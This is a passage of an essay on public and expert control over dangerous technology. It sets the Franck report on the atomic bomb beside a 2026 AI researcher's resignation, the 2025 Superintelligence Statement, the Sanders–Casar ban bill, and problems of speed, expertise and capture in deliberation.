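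Their case rested mainly on a forecast that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race, because the United States could not keep the science secret for long and the attack would destroy the trust it needed for international control. Arthur Compton, who passed the report on, commented that it left out the lives that using the bomb might save. On 16 June a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The first bomb fell on Hiroshima eight weeks after the report was finished.

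So the report failed to change the decision it addressed. The scientists could not appeal to the public, because the project was secret, and the panel that considered alternatives was made up of people who had led the work. The government did not allow publication until 1946. By then, scientists from Chicago and elsewhere were campaigning successfully for civilian control of atomic energy, and the arms race predicted by Franck's group had begun. The arms race does not prove that a demonstration would have prevented it or ended the war.

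Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

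Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do. Coxon did make some suggestions, though they were much less specific than Franck's. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he thought agreements between American companies to control the pace had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He urged researchers to use the moment to press for different conditions. He also objected to a company's staff settling such a gamble in their internal chats.

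It is difficult to tell how much Coxon changed. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, but Anthropic and Altman had both raised the idea by the end of July (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). Within days, dozens of members of Congress were demanding action. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) found proposals for a compulsory "kill switch" and a special committee on AI, but no sign of urgency from Republican leaders, and one senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

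In October Coxon testified to New York's city council, which was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The bill would help people who report a broken rule, but it would do less for someone like Coxon, whose complaint was that the companies' ordinary, apparently legal work was too dangerous. To hear such complaints early, an institution would need a channel to people who do not run the project, and a duty to answer in writing.

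### The superintelligence statement and the ban bill

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 gives scientists and the public separate roles. Its prohibition would last until there was both a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". These conditions resemble the commissioners' two premises, except that public support for going ahead is a verdict on the whole decision, so people could refuse even if they accepted the scientists' assurance. The requirement for public support therefore avoids a launch based on a set of reasons that no single person accepts in full.

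Both conditions are vague, because the statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or whether the public is that of one country or the world. A few dissenting experts might keep the prohibition in place for decades, or a government might declare a consensus because it wanted one. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt endorses both conditions and wants Britain to lead the effort for an international agreement, which would have to define the two conditions.

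The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is stricter in one way and looser in another. They announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to him.

| | 2025 statement | Bill: superintelligence | Bill: other advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the restriction ends | When both conditions hold | Never, unless Congress changes the law | When a new federal department has safety rules and reviews in place |
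| Role of scientists | Broad consensus required | Advise the department | Advise the department |
| Role of the public | Strong support required | Through Congress | Through Congress |

The ban would remain even if every scientist and voter came to think superintelligence safe and desirable. The pause on other advanced AI could end while scientists were divided and most people were opposed, because the sponsors' summary includes no test of public support (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Sanders knew the statement's wording, because his earlier bill to halt the construction of data centres quoted it (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). When he announced the new bill, he said that "people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban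 Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would require the United States to seek international agreements, but people in other countries would have no part in deciding when the American pause ended.

Sponsors of a law can reply that the public normally has its say through elected representatives, and that courts could hardly enforce a condition as loose as "buy-in". The second point is a fair criticism of the drafting, but Congress could make the test precise, for example by requiring a citizens' assembly to report and both houses then to vote before the pause could end.

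The summary of the bill defined superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When the sponsors introduced the bill, the definition covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors say current models already have. By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would outlaw systems that companies use today, and people who recklessly violated it could face criminal penalties.

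A broad definition has a purpose, since a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late. But a law that accidentally bans existing products is hard to justify to the people who depend on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which he thinks might attract Republicans.

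### Speed, expertise and capture

All of these procedures take time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei observed that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". An assembly that takes a year to report might advise on systems that companies have already replaced, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to deliberate about each new model. When a step is irreversible, however, slow deliberation is a reason to stop first and deliberate afterwards, provided the stop does not itself become permanent. Institutions can also agree beforehand on what evidence will trigger a pause, so that officials do not have to begin the moral argument in an emergency.

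A second worry is that ordinary people do not understand the technology. They would have been poor judges of whether nitrogen could burn, but physicists had no special knowledge of how large a risk the people of New Mexico should have to bear. The obvious solution is to let experts estimate the danger and let the public decide how much to accept, but this works only if the experts can produce an estimate. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer, an OpenAI executive at the New York hearing, could not quantify the risk of catastrophe and said that 1, 10 or 20 per cent would all be unacceptable. Without an estimate, an assembly would have to decide how much weight to give disagreement among experts, which is partly a moral question.

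The experts may also have interests of their own. Many people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, or hope to, so an advisory board of the most knowledgeable scientists could easily come to share the industry's outlook. Regulators can be biased the other way. A department whose main purpose is to enforce a ban has little reason to report that the danger has passed. Choosing citizens at random makes a panel harder to pack, but whoever selects the witnesses and writes the briefing papers can still influence its conclusions. One safeguard is to let each side choose some of the witnesses and to give dissenting employees the right to testify without their employer's permission.
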